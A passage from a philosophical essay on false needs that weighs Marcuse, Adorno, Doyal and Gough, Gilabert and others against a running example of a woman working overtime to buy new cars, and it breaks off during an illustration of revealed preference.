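Marcuse asks what tribunal could claim the authority to decide which needs are true. He answers that individuals must decide for themselves, "but only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. As long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer doesn't count as their own. But he adds that no tribunal may decide for them, and he calls any such tribunal "reprehensible".

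These claims are consistent, but they have the uncomfortable implication that at present nobody, including the people who have the needs, has the authority to settle which needs are true. This makes it unclear how to read Marcuse's statement, earlier in the same chapter, that most of the prevailing needs are false. If he is giving a verdict, he is claiming an authority that he says nobody has. If he is predicting what people would say once they were free, he is consistent, but he should be much less confident than he sounds, because nobody yet knows what their answer would be. Feldman, in *Needs*, a short survey of the concept, notes that to decide on our true needs we would have to know what they are without being manipulated. Marcuse lived in the society he was describing, and he doesn't explain why he would be free of its manipulation.

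Whether the answer is circular depends on what "free" means. If a free person is someone without false needs, and a false need is one a free person would reject, then we can't identify either without first identifying the other. If someone still wants a new car after liberation, the critic can say that she isn't free yet. To avoid this, Marcuse needs a description of freedom that doesn't mention false needs, and he has the beginnings of one. Economic freedom would mean not having to struggle every day to earn a living, and intellectual freedom would mean thinking for oneself again after mass indoctrination ends. We could roughly check whether people had a secure income and whether a few companies controlled what they read.

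If Marcuse accepts such a description, he also has to accept the result. People with secure incomes and a free press might still want to relax in front of the television. Their need would be true according to the "last analysis" passage, but it might still be false by the standard of optimal development. Marcuse doesn't say which standard would take priority, so it is unclear whether he thinks free people's answers would make their needs true or would only be good evidence about needs that are true anyway. The first view is a form of subjectivism about well-being, and the second is compatible with objectivism.

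Marcuse complicates his case by saying that liberation always replaces one system of conditioning with another. If so, being free can't mean being unconditioned, and he needs to explain what makes some conditioning, such as parents teaching a child to love music, compatible with giving one's own answer. His reference to interests that benefit from repression helps a little, since most music-loving parents have no such interests.

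Marcuse worried more about a practical circle. People will not free themselves unless they feel a need for freedom, but the needs they already have stifle that need. In *The End of Utopia*, Marcuse (1967) asked an audience in West Berlin how new needs could arise in living people if the entire society was against them, and whether it would take a dictatorship to set them free. He said this was one of the things that troubled him most. In the same discussion he said nobody could be more in favour of democracy than he was, though he thought no existing society had achieved it.

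### MacIntyre and Solinas

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that Marcuse had in effect already chosen the dictatorship. He reviewed Marcuse's latest book, *An Essay on Liberation*, for The New York Review of Books in October 1969. On his reading, Marcuse holds that society has moulded most people so thoroughly that they can neither feel nor voice their true needs, so a minority that includes Marcuse must voice those needs for them and rescue them. MacIntyre says that this leaves a choice between the repressive elite of the present and a liberating elite in the future. He replies that nobody can liberate people from above. Following the young Marx, he writes that "Men must liberate themselves", and he argues that those who treat the majority as material for re-education will make it passive.

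In the tribunal passage, Marcuse rejects the kind of authority that MacIntyre accuses him of claiming. He agrees that people have to free themselves, and asks how people who have been the object of domination can "by themselves create the conditions of freedom". He would have little reason to ask this if he were happy to have a minority do it for them. Judging people's needs is also different from ruling over them. Someone can tell a friend that his job is ruining his life without claiming any right to make him resign.

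But other things Marcuse said and wrote are closer to MacIntyre's description. In Berlin he said that the aim was to transform the will itself, so that people no longer want what they now want. In *An Essay on Liberation*, Marcuse (1969) holds that the needs themselves are at stake, because people reproduce their servitude by satisfying them. And according to MacIntyre, Marcuse argues in "Repressive Tolerance" that a minority with the truth on its side is entitled to suppress harmful opinions. If that is right, somebody has to decide which opinions people may hear, and the decision will affect what they come to want. It is hard to see how such a body would differ from the tribunal Marcuse called reprehensible. So the objection is strong against Marcuse's politics, at least as MacIntyre describes them, and weaker against the bare claim that some needs are false.

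MacIntyre makes a further point that does apply to the bare claim. He thinks a person holds a belief rationally only if he makes clear what evidence would count against it and exposes himself to criticism. People are best placed to criticise claims about their own needs, so a theorist who treats their disagreement as a product of manipulation loses his most useful critics. Marcuse could meet the demand by saying what would refute his second and fourth premises, but not by pointing out that the satisfied man's objections fit the theory.

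Solinas objects that Marcuse judges people's needs by criteria they don't share, which separates the theorist, who knows the truth, from the masses, who see only appearances. Solinas finds this paternalistic. It also puts the critic in the odd position of opposing the people he wants to help, because a refrigerator is a plain advantage for a family that used to be poor. Solinas is not persuaded by the tribunal passage. He says that Marcuse refuses to set up a court, but the critic still overrules people's preferences, so the impasse is only apparent.

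Solinas's objection relies partly on a translation. He quotes the Italian edition, in which people's answers don't count as long as they are *ritenuti incapaci* of autonomy. The phrase normally means "considered incapable", so Solinas writes that the answers don't count as long as the critic considers people manipulated. But Marcuse wrote in English that people are "kept incapable". He was describing something that others do to them, and a critic can be wrong about whether it is happening. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because somebody has to judge whether people are being kept incapable, and for now that is the critic.

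Marcuse concedes part of the charge. In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, he says he has to analyze society from a position "outside" its tendencies because he can no longer find a class that embodies the need for change. In the nineteenth century, he thinks, critics could point to workers who were already fighting for something better. He still holds that the theory must be grounded in what the society is capable of, and that people must come to see the difference between their immediate and their real interests for themselves. His standard therefore comes from what the society could provide rather than from what people now want. This answers Solinas only if unused factories and spare hours are enough to justify the criticism when the people concerned aren't complaining.

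Solinas thinks people often do complain. He recommends immanent critique, which judges a society by its own members' aims and promises. The critic starts from the suffering people report rather than asking whether their desires are genuine. People may suffer, for instance, because the system encourages them to want things and then makes them wait indefinitely or demands too much in return. Solinas thinks most people are perfectly aware of this. An immanent critic has less to say about people who are content. Marcuse would regard that as a serious limitation, since he wanted to explain their contentment.

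### Adorno's refusal to separate true from false needs

Solinas presents Marcuse's view as almost a caricature of what the early Frankfurt School thought about false needs in general. This doesn't fit the philosopher Theodor Adorno, one of the School's central figures, very well. In the summer of 1942 Adorno, who had fled Nazi Germany, took part in a seminar on needs with other exiles in Los Angeles. According to New Left Review's *Introduction to 'Theory of Needs'*, Marcuse and the playwright Bertolt Brecht attended a preliminary meeting at Adorno's home, where the group discussed whether capitalism might one day satisfy everyone's material needs. Marcuse asked how to stop capitalism from taking over socialism's historical task in this way. The answer in the economist Friedrich Pollock's notes is "Don't know". At that meeting Adorno still wanted to understand the difference between genuine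 and false needs historically, but two months later he had apparently moved away from the distinction.

Adorno (1942), in *Theses on Need*, argues that nature and society are mixed in every need, even hunger, which seems the best example of a natural one. Locusts would in principle satisfy hunger, but a hungry person needs food that doesn't disgust them, and what disgusts them depends on the history of their society. A critic therefore can't treat natural needs as basic and the rest as suspect.

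Adorno then describes a dilemma for theorists of need. They can't decide in advance which needs are right and which are wrong, because people already have their needs and ought to get what they need now. But they also have to recognise that these needs are products of a class society. Adorno concludes that we can't neatly separate what is human in a need from what results from repression. He says that the "impenetrability" ("indistinguishability" in another translation) of authentic and false needs belongs essentially to class domination. As long as some people dominate others, the activities that keep people alive also oppress them.

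Marcuse and Adorno also disagree about what has to change first. In Berlin, Marcuse named the lack of a need for change as one of the main obstacles to it. Adorno thinks that if production aimed unconditionally at satisfying people's needs, including those capitalism has produced, the needs themselves would change. He therefore sees no point in sorting them beforehand. He says worries about whether people's needs are legitimate arise when commissions start to classify them and replace part of someone's bread ration with Gershwin records. Marcuse also rejects such commissions, but he keeps their categories of needs.

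Adorno says that nobody can separate true from false needs, yet he finds it absurd to think that a revolutionary society would call for Hedy Lamarr's bad acting or Campbell's bad soups. In *The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno*, Nevasto (2019) asks how Adorno can criticise capitalism for distorting our needs if we can't know which needs are genuine, and argues that Adorno's views on need can to a significant extent be made coherent.

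The *Theses* themselves suggest one way out, which is to look for needs that fail on their own terms. Adorno says that the trouble with so-called superficial needs is that people seek a fulfilment in them that cheats them of fulfilment. Suppose a man goes to the cinema to get away from the monotony of his job, and sits through the same plot every week. A critic doesn't have to know the man's true needs to say that he isn't getting what he came for. But this works only for people who are disappointed, or would be if they paid attention. If the man likes the plot and comes out refreshed, Adorno's criticism doesn't apply to him, whereas Marcuse can still call his need false. This argument doesn't seem enough to support the prediction about Hedy Lamarr.

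### Marcuse's verdict on the overtime case

Marcuse would almost certainly say that the woman's need for a new car every three years is false. The needs he thinks society imposes include stupefying work where it is no longer necessary, and ways of relaxing that soothe and prolong the stupor. In *An Essay on Liberation*, he adds the need to keep renewing one's gadgets and machines. He says the automobile is not repressive in itself, but becomes repressive when people's sense of who they are depends on it and they have to buy that sense back on the market. The woman works extra hours to pay for the car, and she will keep working them as long as she wants the next one.

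Neither her mistake about the repairs nor her pleasure in the car matters much to this verdict. Repairs would actually cost 900 dollars a year, and she earns 3,600 in overtime, so a quarter of her extra hours would pay to keep the old car running. If she has to drive to work, Marcuse could accept that she needs those hours as things stand. The other three quarters pay for having a new car, and he would call those hours unnecessary.

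Marcuse can't support the verdict with her remark, on the quiet evening, that she would rather have the time with her children. If manipulation disqualifies her answer when she asks for another shift, it disqualifies her answer in the evening too, and one evening off is not what he means by freedom. Solinas's approach is easier to apply here because he could start from her remark as a complaint about what she gives up. Marcuse has to argue from the society she lives in. He would have to show that it could give her both transport and free time, that someone with an interest in her long hours gave her the idea of replacing the car every three years, and that having a new car makes her less likely to ask why she works so much. The case includes none of this, and evidence that she enjoys the car would not help either side.

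## The theory of human nature behind false needs

Marcuse judged needs by whether they fit the optimal development of all individuals. Unlike an acorn, which develops into an oak, a person can develop in many different ways, and a critic who thinks that some of the resulting lives have gone wrong has to explain why. She might appeal to a theory of human nature, of what is good for people, or only of what harms them. Critics who believe they need a theory of human nature can often use one of the other two instead.

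### Kontos, Leiss and Macpherson

William Leiss, a former pupil of Marcuse's, rejected the distinction between true and false needs in a 1976 book about consumer society. His friend Kontos (1979) replied in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody can discuss human needs without an ontology, meaning an account of what human beings essentially are. A critic can't say that certain needs are truly human and also claim to know nothing about the beings who have them. Kontos compares this to imagining a face with no features.

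Kontos thinks that people who deny having an ontology usually have one anyway. Hannah Arendt, for example, claimed that we cannot know human nature, but she analysed the human condition under the headings of labour, work and action. Leiss had described consumers searching futilely for satisfaction among commodities, and Kontos takes this to presuppose a better kind of life, in which people live in balance with nature and look beyond possessions. Leiss may have presupposed this, but his description doesn't require it, because if shoppers are looking for satisfaction and don't find it, their search is futile by their own standards.

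In Kontos's own ontology, the human essence is free, creative activity. He takes this from Marcuse and the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who both took it from Marx. Macpherson summarizes Marx as holding that the truly human need is to transform nature, oneself and one's relations with other people creatively. Leiter counts this expressive need among our intrinsic interests. Kontos refuses to say in advance what free people would do. Similarly, one can know that somebody is intelligent without being able to list her future thoughts.

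Kontos admits that a claim about human nature is hard to support. History contains cruelty and generosity, war and peace, and a theorist who calls only one side human nature is being arbitrary. He says that neither logical proof nor the methods of natural science will settle the matter. Instead, he looks at how people suffer when they can't be what they could be, and treats anxiety, loneliness, troubled sleep and frenzied possessiveness as signs of that unrealized potential. He also borrows Marcuse's observation that ideals can have meaning beyond the societies that produce them. The ideal of loyalty, for example, helped to keep feudal vassals in their place, but the story of Tristan is about more than vassals.

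This evidence fits too many theories. Someone who believed that human beings are essentially religious could blame the same troubled sleep on the loss of God. Relying on misery is also awkward for Kontos because he distinguishes the dominated, who have false needs, from slaves, who don't. Slaves experience their condition as bad even if they think it natural, whereas the dominated can experience theirs as a kind of paradise. If misery is the evidence for a thwarted essence, it is unclear what Kontos should say about a dominated person who sleeps well. He claims only to have suggested that free, creative activity is the right postulate, and adds that he is in good company.

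Leiss (1979), in *Ontology and the "Civilizing Moment" of Capital*, accepts the postulate for the sake of argument and replies that very little follows from it. People who agree that free, creative activity is the human essence can still disagree about whether to reform capitalism or abolish it. Marx praised capitalism for freeing people from the limited needs of earlier societies. A person could therefore accept Marx's whole framework and conclude that capitalism hasn't finished doing so, and that more capitalism is the best available way to promote creative activity. Leiss doesn't endorse this conclusion, and says many would find it extremely dubious, but he sees no inconsistency in it. He also asks Kontos what it means to say that market relations dehumanize us, and whether the remedy is to get rid of them.

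The premise that creativity is good is a weak one, and Leiss seems right that it can't support a theory of how capitalism distorts needs without a lot of help from economics and psychology. But this doesn't show that a critic can do without it. A dietician has to assume that people should be healthy, even though no particular diet follows from that assumption alone.

### How broadly to define "need"

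In *Second and Third Thoughts on Needs and Wants*, Macpherson (1979) suggests that the dispute depends partly on which of three definitions of "need" people use. On the narrow definition, people need only what keeps them alive, such as air, water, food and shelter, and these needs don't change over time. On the intermediate definition, they also need whatever keeps them efficient as workers. These needs vary with the work, so an air traffic controller may need releases from tension that a ditch-digger doesn't. On the broad definition, people need whatever would enable them to use and develop their human capacities if existing technology were fully used.

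Macpherson thinks the distinction between true and false needs becomes important only on the broad definition. Nobody's need for air is false, and whether a controller needs a rest depends on how many planes she can safely handle. But on the broad definition, Macpherson can ask whether even the most advanced human society would have to meet a given need, or whether only an exploitative society requires it. He calls needs of the second kind falsely necessary.

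Macpherson mentions that people in sprawling cities come to need transport to get to work. Suppose that a city sprawls only because landowners profit from it, and that a better-run society would have built homes near the factories. A worker's need for a bus is then falsely necessary in Macpherson's sense, but she will still lose her job if she doesn't catch it. Calling her need false is a criticism of the city and gives her no reason to stop taking the bus.

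Macpherson rejects the picture of human beings as consumers with infinite appetites in favor of one in which they exert and develop their capacities. Kontos agrees that the first picture is wrong, but objects that it doesn't follow that the second is right, because there are others. An ascetic, for example, rejects both endless possessions and the technology that is supposed to set people free. Macpherson concedes that such views existed in the past, but replies that no significant school of political theory today, including anarchists, Maoists and libertarians, would dissent more than marginally from his pair of options. Even if he is right about the schools, their agreement about the options is poor evidence that no other option is correct.

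Macpherson ends with a second test, which counts needs as true if a rational economy without class domination could meet them with present technology. This seems too generous. Such an economy could probably supply everyone with a gold-coloured telephone, but that wouldn't show that anybody needs one. To exclude it, Macpherson has to go back to the broad definition and ask which capacities the telephone helps people develop and which capacities are worth developing.

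### Fitzgerald's charge

Fitzgerald (1985), in *Human Needs and Politics*, thinks that theorists use the word "need" to avoid admitting that they are making this sort of judgment. A critic can find out what people want by asking or watching them, but to find out what they need, she must first decide which of their many tendencies are worth encouraging. People tend both to compete and to cooperate. A theorist who admires ambition will say that they need power, while one who admires kindness will say that they need trust. Once the theorist has called her favourites "needs", they sound like facts that psychologists discovered, and it seems to follow that governments ought to provide for them. Fitzgerald says that using the word this way confuses what is with what ought to be.

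As evidence, he points out that it sounds fine to say that people need love or knowledge but strange to say that they need to be sadistic, even though sadistic tendencies exist. The psychologist Abraham Maslow's "need for self-actualization" has the same problem. A murderer who develops his talent for murder has actualized something in himself, but Maslow meant that people should realize their good potentialities, so he needed a prior view about which ones are good.

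The charge is a good one against anyone who claims to have derived a politics from psychology alone, but it doesn't show that judgments about needs are mistaken. Fitzgerald himself says that a theorist can make them empirical by setting out a particular model of human excellence and then investigating what people need to achieve it. If Kontos says openly that he values creative activity, and that certain jobs make people less capable of it, he has made a value judgment and a factual claim, which readers can assess separately.

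Like MacIntyre, Fitzgerald fears that a politics of needs gives power to an elite, in this case experts. He is right to worry, but the danger doesn't show whether the experts are wrong.

### Is every need for some end?

Fitzgerald remarks that a person who intends to commit suicide does not need to breathe. This makes sense only if needs depend on a person's ends, as Brian Barry thought. The philosophers Antony Flew and Alan White took a similar view. If they are right, Marcuse's term "false needs" is misleading. A need could go wrong because the thing needed doesn't serve the end, which is an ordinary mistake about means, or because the end is bad, in which case the critic should say what is wrong with the end. Barry allowed that context makes clear that the end of some human needs is something like health, but he held that the only interesting questions are about ends.

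McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, reconstructs and rejects Flew's argument. Flew observes that when someone claims to need a thing, it is "never inept to ask: 'What for?'" For example, a person needs food to stay healthy or a lift to get to Manchester. Flew infers that every need is conditional on some purpose, and links people's needs to what they want, or would want if they could.

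McLeod accepts that whatever people need, they need for something, but he argues that this can be an outcome that is nobody's purpose. A person needs oxygen to breathe whether or not she wants to breathe. If she swallows a poison, she needs the antidote whatever she desires at that moment. A wild plant needs water even if no gardener cares about it.

A defender of Flew might reply that a plant has ends too, since its roots are for taking up water. McLeod argues that if "ends" means only the aims of beings with minds, a world containing only plants would have no needs in it, which is hard to believe. If "ends" also includes biological functions, Flew has the explanation backwards, since roots have their function because of what the plant needs to live.

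I find it hard to see how Flew could avoid this, at least for biological needs. But McLeod separates what needs depend on from whether they give anyone a reason to act, and the second question matters more for false needs. A weed will die without water, but that fact gives most gardeners no reason to water it. Barry could give up the claim that every need serves a purpose and still insist that we have to evaluate the outcome.

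Wiggins would reply that harm is already part of what he means by a categorical need, but he doesn't think all such needs are equally serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on needs, the ones that matter morally for Wiggins are "vital", meaning that going without the thing would be bad for the person, the need is hard to modify, and hardly anything else would do instead. A critic can therefore question a supposed need without asking who instilled it. She can ask what harm would follow without the thing, whether the person could come to manage without it, and whether something cheaper would serve.

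The same entry describes how Harry Frankfurt sorts needs by their relation to desire. Some needs depend on a desire the person could give up. Others depend on a desire the person can't give up, such as an addiction. Still others don't depend on desire at all, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt thinks that going without harms people only in the last two cases.

Addiction is a problem for Marcuse's talk of false needs. Suppose a tobacco company deliberately got a man addicted. His need for cigarettes is a clear example of a false need, since others imposed it for profit and it makes him less free. Yet on Frankfurt's view it has the moral force of a real need, because he will suffer without them. Macpherson takes a similar observation from Rousseau, who thought new comforts become real needs once lacking them is more painful than having them is pleasant. So a need can be false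 in its origin even though leaving it unmet does real harm. A critic may therefore be wrong to take away the man's cigarettes overnight, even if he should never have become addicted.

### Doyal and Gough: needs from serious harm

If needs are what people must have to avoid harm, the critic has to say what harm is, and Wiggins's tests don't settle that. Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to define harm without relying on a contested picture of the good life in their 1991 book *A Theory of Human Need*. Gough (2014) restates the argument in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*. Part of its motivation is that economists who count only preferences can't explain why a starving child's wish for water differs in kind from an epicure's wish for more seasoning. Henry Shue made this point, and noted that the main difference economists see between such wishes is how much people will pay.

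The derivation goes as follows.

1. A need is a goal that everyone can be said to have, because people who fail to achieve it suffer serious harm of an objective kind. Wants come from a person's particular preferences and culture.
2. Serious harm is "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", whatever the vision happens to be. Feeling anxious or unhappy isn't the same thing.
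3. People can pursue their aims only on the basis of successful interaction with others, in the past, present or future. Serious harm therefore includes being unable to take part in social life, and everyone has a basic interest in taking part without serious arbitrary limits.
4. To pursue any aim, a person has to form it, have beliefs about how to achieve it, and act on those beliefs.
5. She can't do this unless she is alive and reasonably healthy, and has enough autonomy, meaning the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Health and autonomy are therefore the basic needs.
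6. Social scientists can find out what people require for health and autonomy in general. The resulting list of "intermediate" needs includes nutritious food, clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, security in childhood, significant relationships, economic security and education.
7. Particular societies meet these needs with different things, which Doyal and Gough call satisfiers.

The third step probably holds even for a hermit who wants above all to avoid social life, because it includes the word "past", and somebody must have taught him to talk and to grow food. The step from "everyone needs this to pursue their aims" to "everyone has an interest in it" is also plausible, because a person can want the ability to pursue her aims before she knows what they will be.

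This makes the theory less opposed to Barry's view than it first appears. Doyal and Gough in effect accept that needs serve ends, but they look for things that serve practically every end a person could have. A critic can then show that someone needs health without first showing that the person's ends are good. The critic also needs little theory of human nature beyond the assumptions that people have bodies, live among others and act on their beliefs, which even Leiss could hardly object to.

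Soper (1993), reviewing *A Theory of Human Need* under the book's own title, admires the project but sees a dilemma for any theory of universal needs. If the theorist says only that everybody needs whatever is essential for life and the good, hardly anyone will disagree, but a government couldn't use the claim to decide what to build. The more detail the theorist adds, the greater the risk of presenting one culture's idea of a good life as an objective need. Soper suspects that Aristotle's list of needs would have included wine, leisure and democratic institutions for male citizens, and something else for women and slaves.

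Doyal and Gough try to avoid the dilemma by distinguishing needs from the satisfiers that meet them. For example, Inuit villagers and people in a malarial swamp both need protection from hazards in their environment, but only the second group needs mosquito nets. The distinction works well here, but less well for an "appropriate" education, since people disagree about what education is for. Soper also reports that Doyal and Gough use national statistics to identify Sweden as the best average performer, and treat its level of provision as the standard for judging long-term need satisfaction everywhere. That standard may be excellent, but a relativist will ask why other societies should be judged by it.

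Still, Soper thinks the relativists are worse. If we can never judge the needs of people in another culture, those who would rather not help them have a respectable excuse.

A further difficulty, which matters more for false needs, concerns autonomy. Doyal and Gough say that if need were just a matter of preference, we would find nothing wrong with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs, sex and ignorance keep everybody content. But it isn't clear that their own definition of harm condemns it, since most of Huxley's citizens are healthy and pursue their modest aims without much difficulty. Doyal and Gough can criticize this society by appealing to their "critical optimum", a higher standard that also requires people to be able to question their form of life, take part in changing it, or leave for another culture.

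But a person can pursue some aims without this ability. A farmer who has never doubted the customs of his village may achieve everything he sets out to do. Doyal and Gough could reply that without the ability to question his aims, he would be stuck with them if they turned out to be bad. I think this is a fairly good reply, but it assumes that a person's aims can be bad for him even when he is content with them, and the first five steps of the derivation don't show which aims those are.

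### Gilabert: what is good for people

In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, Gilabert thinks that critics should stop trying to avoid this question. He is an objectivist about well-being and holds that someone's real interests are in what actually benefits them. A "false" or merely apparent interest is an interest in something that only seems to benefit them.

He supports objectivism by asking whether things are good because we want them or whether we should want them because they are good. The second seems right to him. When people change their minds about what to pursue, they often say the new thing was better for them all along. A man who starts playing with his grandchildren at seventy doesn't usually say that it became worthwhile only when he began to want it.

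Gilabert admits, as Leiter does, that subjectivists can also say people are wrong about their interests. Perhaps the grandfather would have wanted to play years earlier if he had known what it was like. Gilabert finds this explanation less compelling, but he doesn't claim to have refuted subjectivism in general.

To find out which things are objectively good, he recommends a test by the philosopher Brad Hooker. The test compares two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of something, such as friendship. If the life with more friendship seems better for the person living it, the next step is to look for the best explanation. The explanation might be only that friends are fun. But if that life still seems better when both are equally pleasant, then friendship itself is probably one of the things that make a life go well.

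The test relies on the judgment of whoever does the imagining, and philosophers may not be typical in how much they value achievement and knowledge. Gilabert recognizes that our intuitions may themselves be products of ideology. His remedy is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. He wants people from different classes and backgrounds to take part, and to be ready to give up even firm convictions. This should remove some biases, though it can't remove one that everybody shares.

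Gilabert separates what is good for people from what is natural to them. Perfectionists hold that a life goes well to the extent that a person develops and exercises their capacities, and traditional perfectionists have in mind the capacities that make us human. Gilabert has two doubts about the traditional view. Some human being lacks almost any feature supposed to define human beings, whichever feature we choose. A feature can also be widespread without being good for anyone, and may even be harmful. Both doubts are problems for Kontos. Some people with severe brain damage are incapable of much creative activity, though they are certainly human, and Kontos knows that cruelty is very common.

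Gilabert prefers a revised perfectionism, on which a person's well-being depends on their own valuable features, whether or not everyone else has them. This avoids both doubts, but only by replacing the standard of what is human with the standard of what is valuable. The critic then has to say which features are valuable, and she can't learn that by studying the species.

So calling a need false requires some view about what benefits or harms people, but it doesn't require a theory of human nature, at least if that means a list of features that all and only human beings share. The view doesn't have to be complete. Someone can be sure that loneliness is bad for children without knowing whether writing poetry is good for adults. The view doesn't have to be objectivist either.

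### What evidence can add

In the 1960s, the political scientist Christian Bay tried to identify true needs by observing what happens to people who go without. He proposed that a human need is any tendency whose continued frustration leads to pathological behaviour, and he listed suicide, homicide, psychosis, severe neurosis and severe addiction as clear cases of pathology.

Fitzgerald's discussion of Bay shows a problem with the proposal. An old man with incurable cancer may decide to end his life for good reasons, so not every suicide is a symptom of a frustrated need. Bay himself worried about the opposite case, a person whose deprived childhood turns him into a perfect accountant who can't do anything warm or playful. He will never appear in the statistics, but he seems to have missed something. In both cases we judge whether the outcome is bad before we decide whether there was an unmet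 need, so we can't get that judgment from the statistics.

Bay then turned to Maslow, who arranged needs in five levels: physical needs, safety, affection, esteem and self-actualization. According to Maslow, the higher needs become active only in people whose lower needs have been reasonably well met at some time in their lives, though such people may later sacrifice the lower for the higher, as Gandhi did when he fasted. The order of the needs can be tested, and Maslow would be wrong about it if psychologists found many people who had never had enough to eat but cared a great deal about their neighbours' respect. If he were right, we would know when people come to want esteem, but we would still have to ask whether they should want it and from whom.

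Happiness surveys seem more promising, because most people agree that happiness is good. Gough cites Richard Easterlin's finding that, above a fairly modest income, further growth in real incomes isn't associated with greater happiness. A follower of Marcuse might take this as evidence that people in rich countries don't need most of what they buy. But Gough also points out that people adjust their expectations as their circumstances improve or worsen, so unchanged happiness scores may show that expectations rose along with incomes. He adds that respondents in some East Asian countries report lower well-being because their cultures encourage modesty, so comparing countries is risky. Even a perfect measure would only identify what makes people happy, and Huxley's citizens would score very well on it.

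One could instead ask people what they think human beings need. The answers would vary, since a Bedouin may mention camels and a New Yorker the internet, but many people would presumably agree on food and safety. Such a survey could show how people use the word "need", which would be of some interest to Barry and Wiggins. It couldn't show that the answers are right, because people can agree on something false. Fitzgerald compares agreement about values to agreement that the earth is flat.

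Evidence is most useful once the critic has committed to a standard. If she holds that people need to be healthy, doctors can tell her whether night shifts damage the heart. If she thinks friendship is good in itself, sociologists can find out whether long commutes leave people with fewer friends. She might also discover that a need she took to be false serves her standard. She may think that young people don't need their phones, then learn that those who give them up lose touch with everyone they know. The findings can refute her claim about the phones, but not her view that friendship is good, which she didn't get from the findings.

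### What each theory implies about the overtime case

The woman in the overtime case says that she needs a new car every three years. Barry and Flew would ask what she needs it for. If she wants cheap transport, she doesn't need it, because her old car costs only 900 dollars a year to repair. If she wants to drive a new car, she does need one, so the critic has to argue instead that driving a new car isn't worth 3,600 dollars of overtime a year.

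On Wiggins's account, her need for transport may well be vital if she would lose her job without it, but her need for a new car isn't, since the old one will do. Frankfurt would ask whether she could drop the desire. She still had it after learning the true cost of repairs, which is some evidence that it is stubborn, but comparing it to an addiction would be an exaggeration.

Macpherson's narrow definition doesn't include cars. On his intermediate definition, she may need one for work, but the old car is again enough. On the broad definition, she needs the new car only if it helps her develop her capacities, and it is hard to think of a capacity it would help develop. But this shows only that she doesn't need the new car. To call her need false in Macpherson's sense, the critic must also show that an exploitative economy requires people to feel such needs, which the facts of the case don't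 establish. Kontos would probably treat her remark on the quiet evening as a sign that a better self survives in her. An evening with her children isn't obviously a creative activity, though, and she may do something creative with the car, such as repainting it on weekends.

For Doyal and Gough, the new car is a want, and there may be nothing wrong with it. They would look at the overtime. If she is so tired that her health suffers, or if her children hardly see her, she is failing to meet some of the needs on their list, including significant relationships and her children's security. If she works only a few extra hours a month, she and her children probably have enough of both, and Doyal and Gough would have no reason to object to how she spends the rest of her time.

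Gilabert can go further, because his theory covers more than what people need to avoid serious harm. He would ask what the overtime is like. His examples of alienated work include taking orders without any say, repeating tasks that use none of one's talents, and working among people who are indifferent or hostile. Such work frustrates interests in self-determination, personal development and cooperation. If her shifts are like that, she is giving up more than she may realize, particularly if she has come to accept that work is good only for the pay. If she enjoys the work and likes her colleagues, the overtime may do her some good apart from the car.

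He could also apply Hooker's test to two versions of her life, one with the new car and the overtime, the other with the old car and more evenings at home. Many people would choose the second for her. But the two lives differ in more than one respect, and he would have to count her pleasure in the car, since he accepts that enjoyment benefits people. Under his theory, she can be wrong about which life is better for her. He can't use it to work out how many evenings at home are worth a new car, though, and she probably knows more than he does about the car and the evenings.

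## The case for taking people's choices as final

If the woman in the overtime case knows more than any theorist about her car and her evenings, perhaps nobody else should get to say that she wants the wrong thing. People who hold this view can still think that people often want things that do them no good. They can treat each person's choice as final in the way that a referee's decision is final. The decision stands even when it is mistaken, because football would be worse if the crowd could overturn it.

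### What other people don't know

The most familiar argument is that people know their own circumstances best. An official who decides that nobody needs a second pair of boots may not know that one man stands in wet concrete all day. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill admitted that people make mistakes. But in a passage that Isaiah Berlin quotes in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Mill says that the errors a person makes against advice and warning are a much smaller evil than letting others force on him what they think is good. On this view, others may still advise and warn him.

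How well people can judge for themselves depends on the subject. A mechanic could have corrected the woman's estimate of her repair bill, but he probably doesn't know what her evenings at home are like. By this argument, then, she has more authority on whether an evening at home is worth giving up a shift than on what a gearbox costs.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a version of this argument that doesn't require the individual to be well informed. In *The Case for Freedom*, an extract published by the Foundation for Economic Education, he defends liberty chiefly because everyone is ignorant of many of the things their welfare depends on. If anyone could know all of these things, including what people will want in future, he thinks there would be little case for liberty. This is a good argument against an authority that wants to choose for millions of people, but it is weaker against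 someone who knows the relevant facts about one person, such as a sister who has seen the invoices.

Berlin warns against defending freedom entirely by its good results. Mill thought that people discover the truth and develop independent characters only when they are free. Berlin replies that integrity and love of truth seem to have grown at least as often in strict communities, such as those of the Scottish Calvinists. Someone who valued freedom only for producing people of such character would have to give it up wherever discipline produced more of them.

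Knowing little about another person is a reason to be slow to call what they want a mistake, and even slower to act on that judgment, but it doesn't show that the judgment is wrong.

### What choices reveal

Economists developed a way of studying wants without judging them. Alfred Marshall wrote that the economist studies mental states through their manifestations, and treats two of them as equal for his purposes if they are equally strong incentives to act. Galbraith, in *The Affluent Society* (1958, revised 1998), points out that Marshall called this only a starting point, but economists have been content to stay there. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and tried to build the theory of demand on choices alone. His main tool, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is the rule that if a person chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not choose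 the other whenever she could afford the first.

Suppose Lena, an office worker, gets a 10-dollar canteen voucher each week and loses whatever she doesn't spend. In week one, a coffee costs 1 dollar and a sandwich costs 2 dollars. In week two, the prices are swapped. For simplicity, she considers only two bundles.

| Bundle | Cost in week one | Cost in week two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coffees and 4 sandwiches | $10 | $8 |
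| 4 coffees and 2 sandwiches | $8 | $10 |

She can afford either bundle in either week. If she buys the one with more sandwiches both times, her choices are consistent, and an economist will say she has revealed a preference for it. If she buys the one with more sandwiches in week one and the one with more coffee in week two, she violates the axiom, because each week she turns down the bundle she buys in the other. No fixed ranking that puts one bundle above the other could produce both choices.

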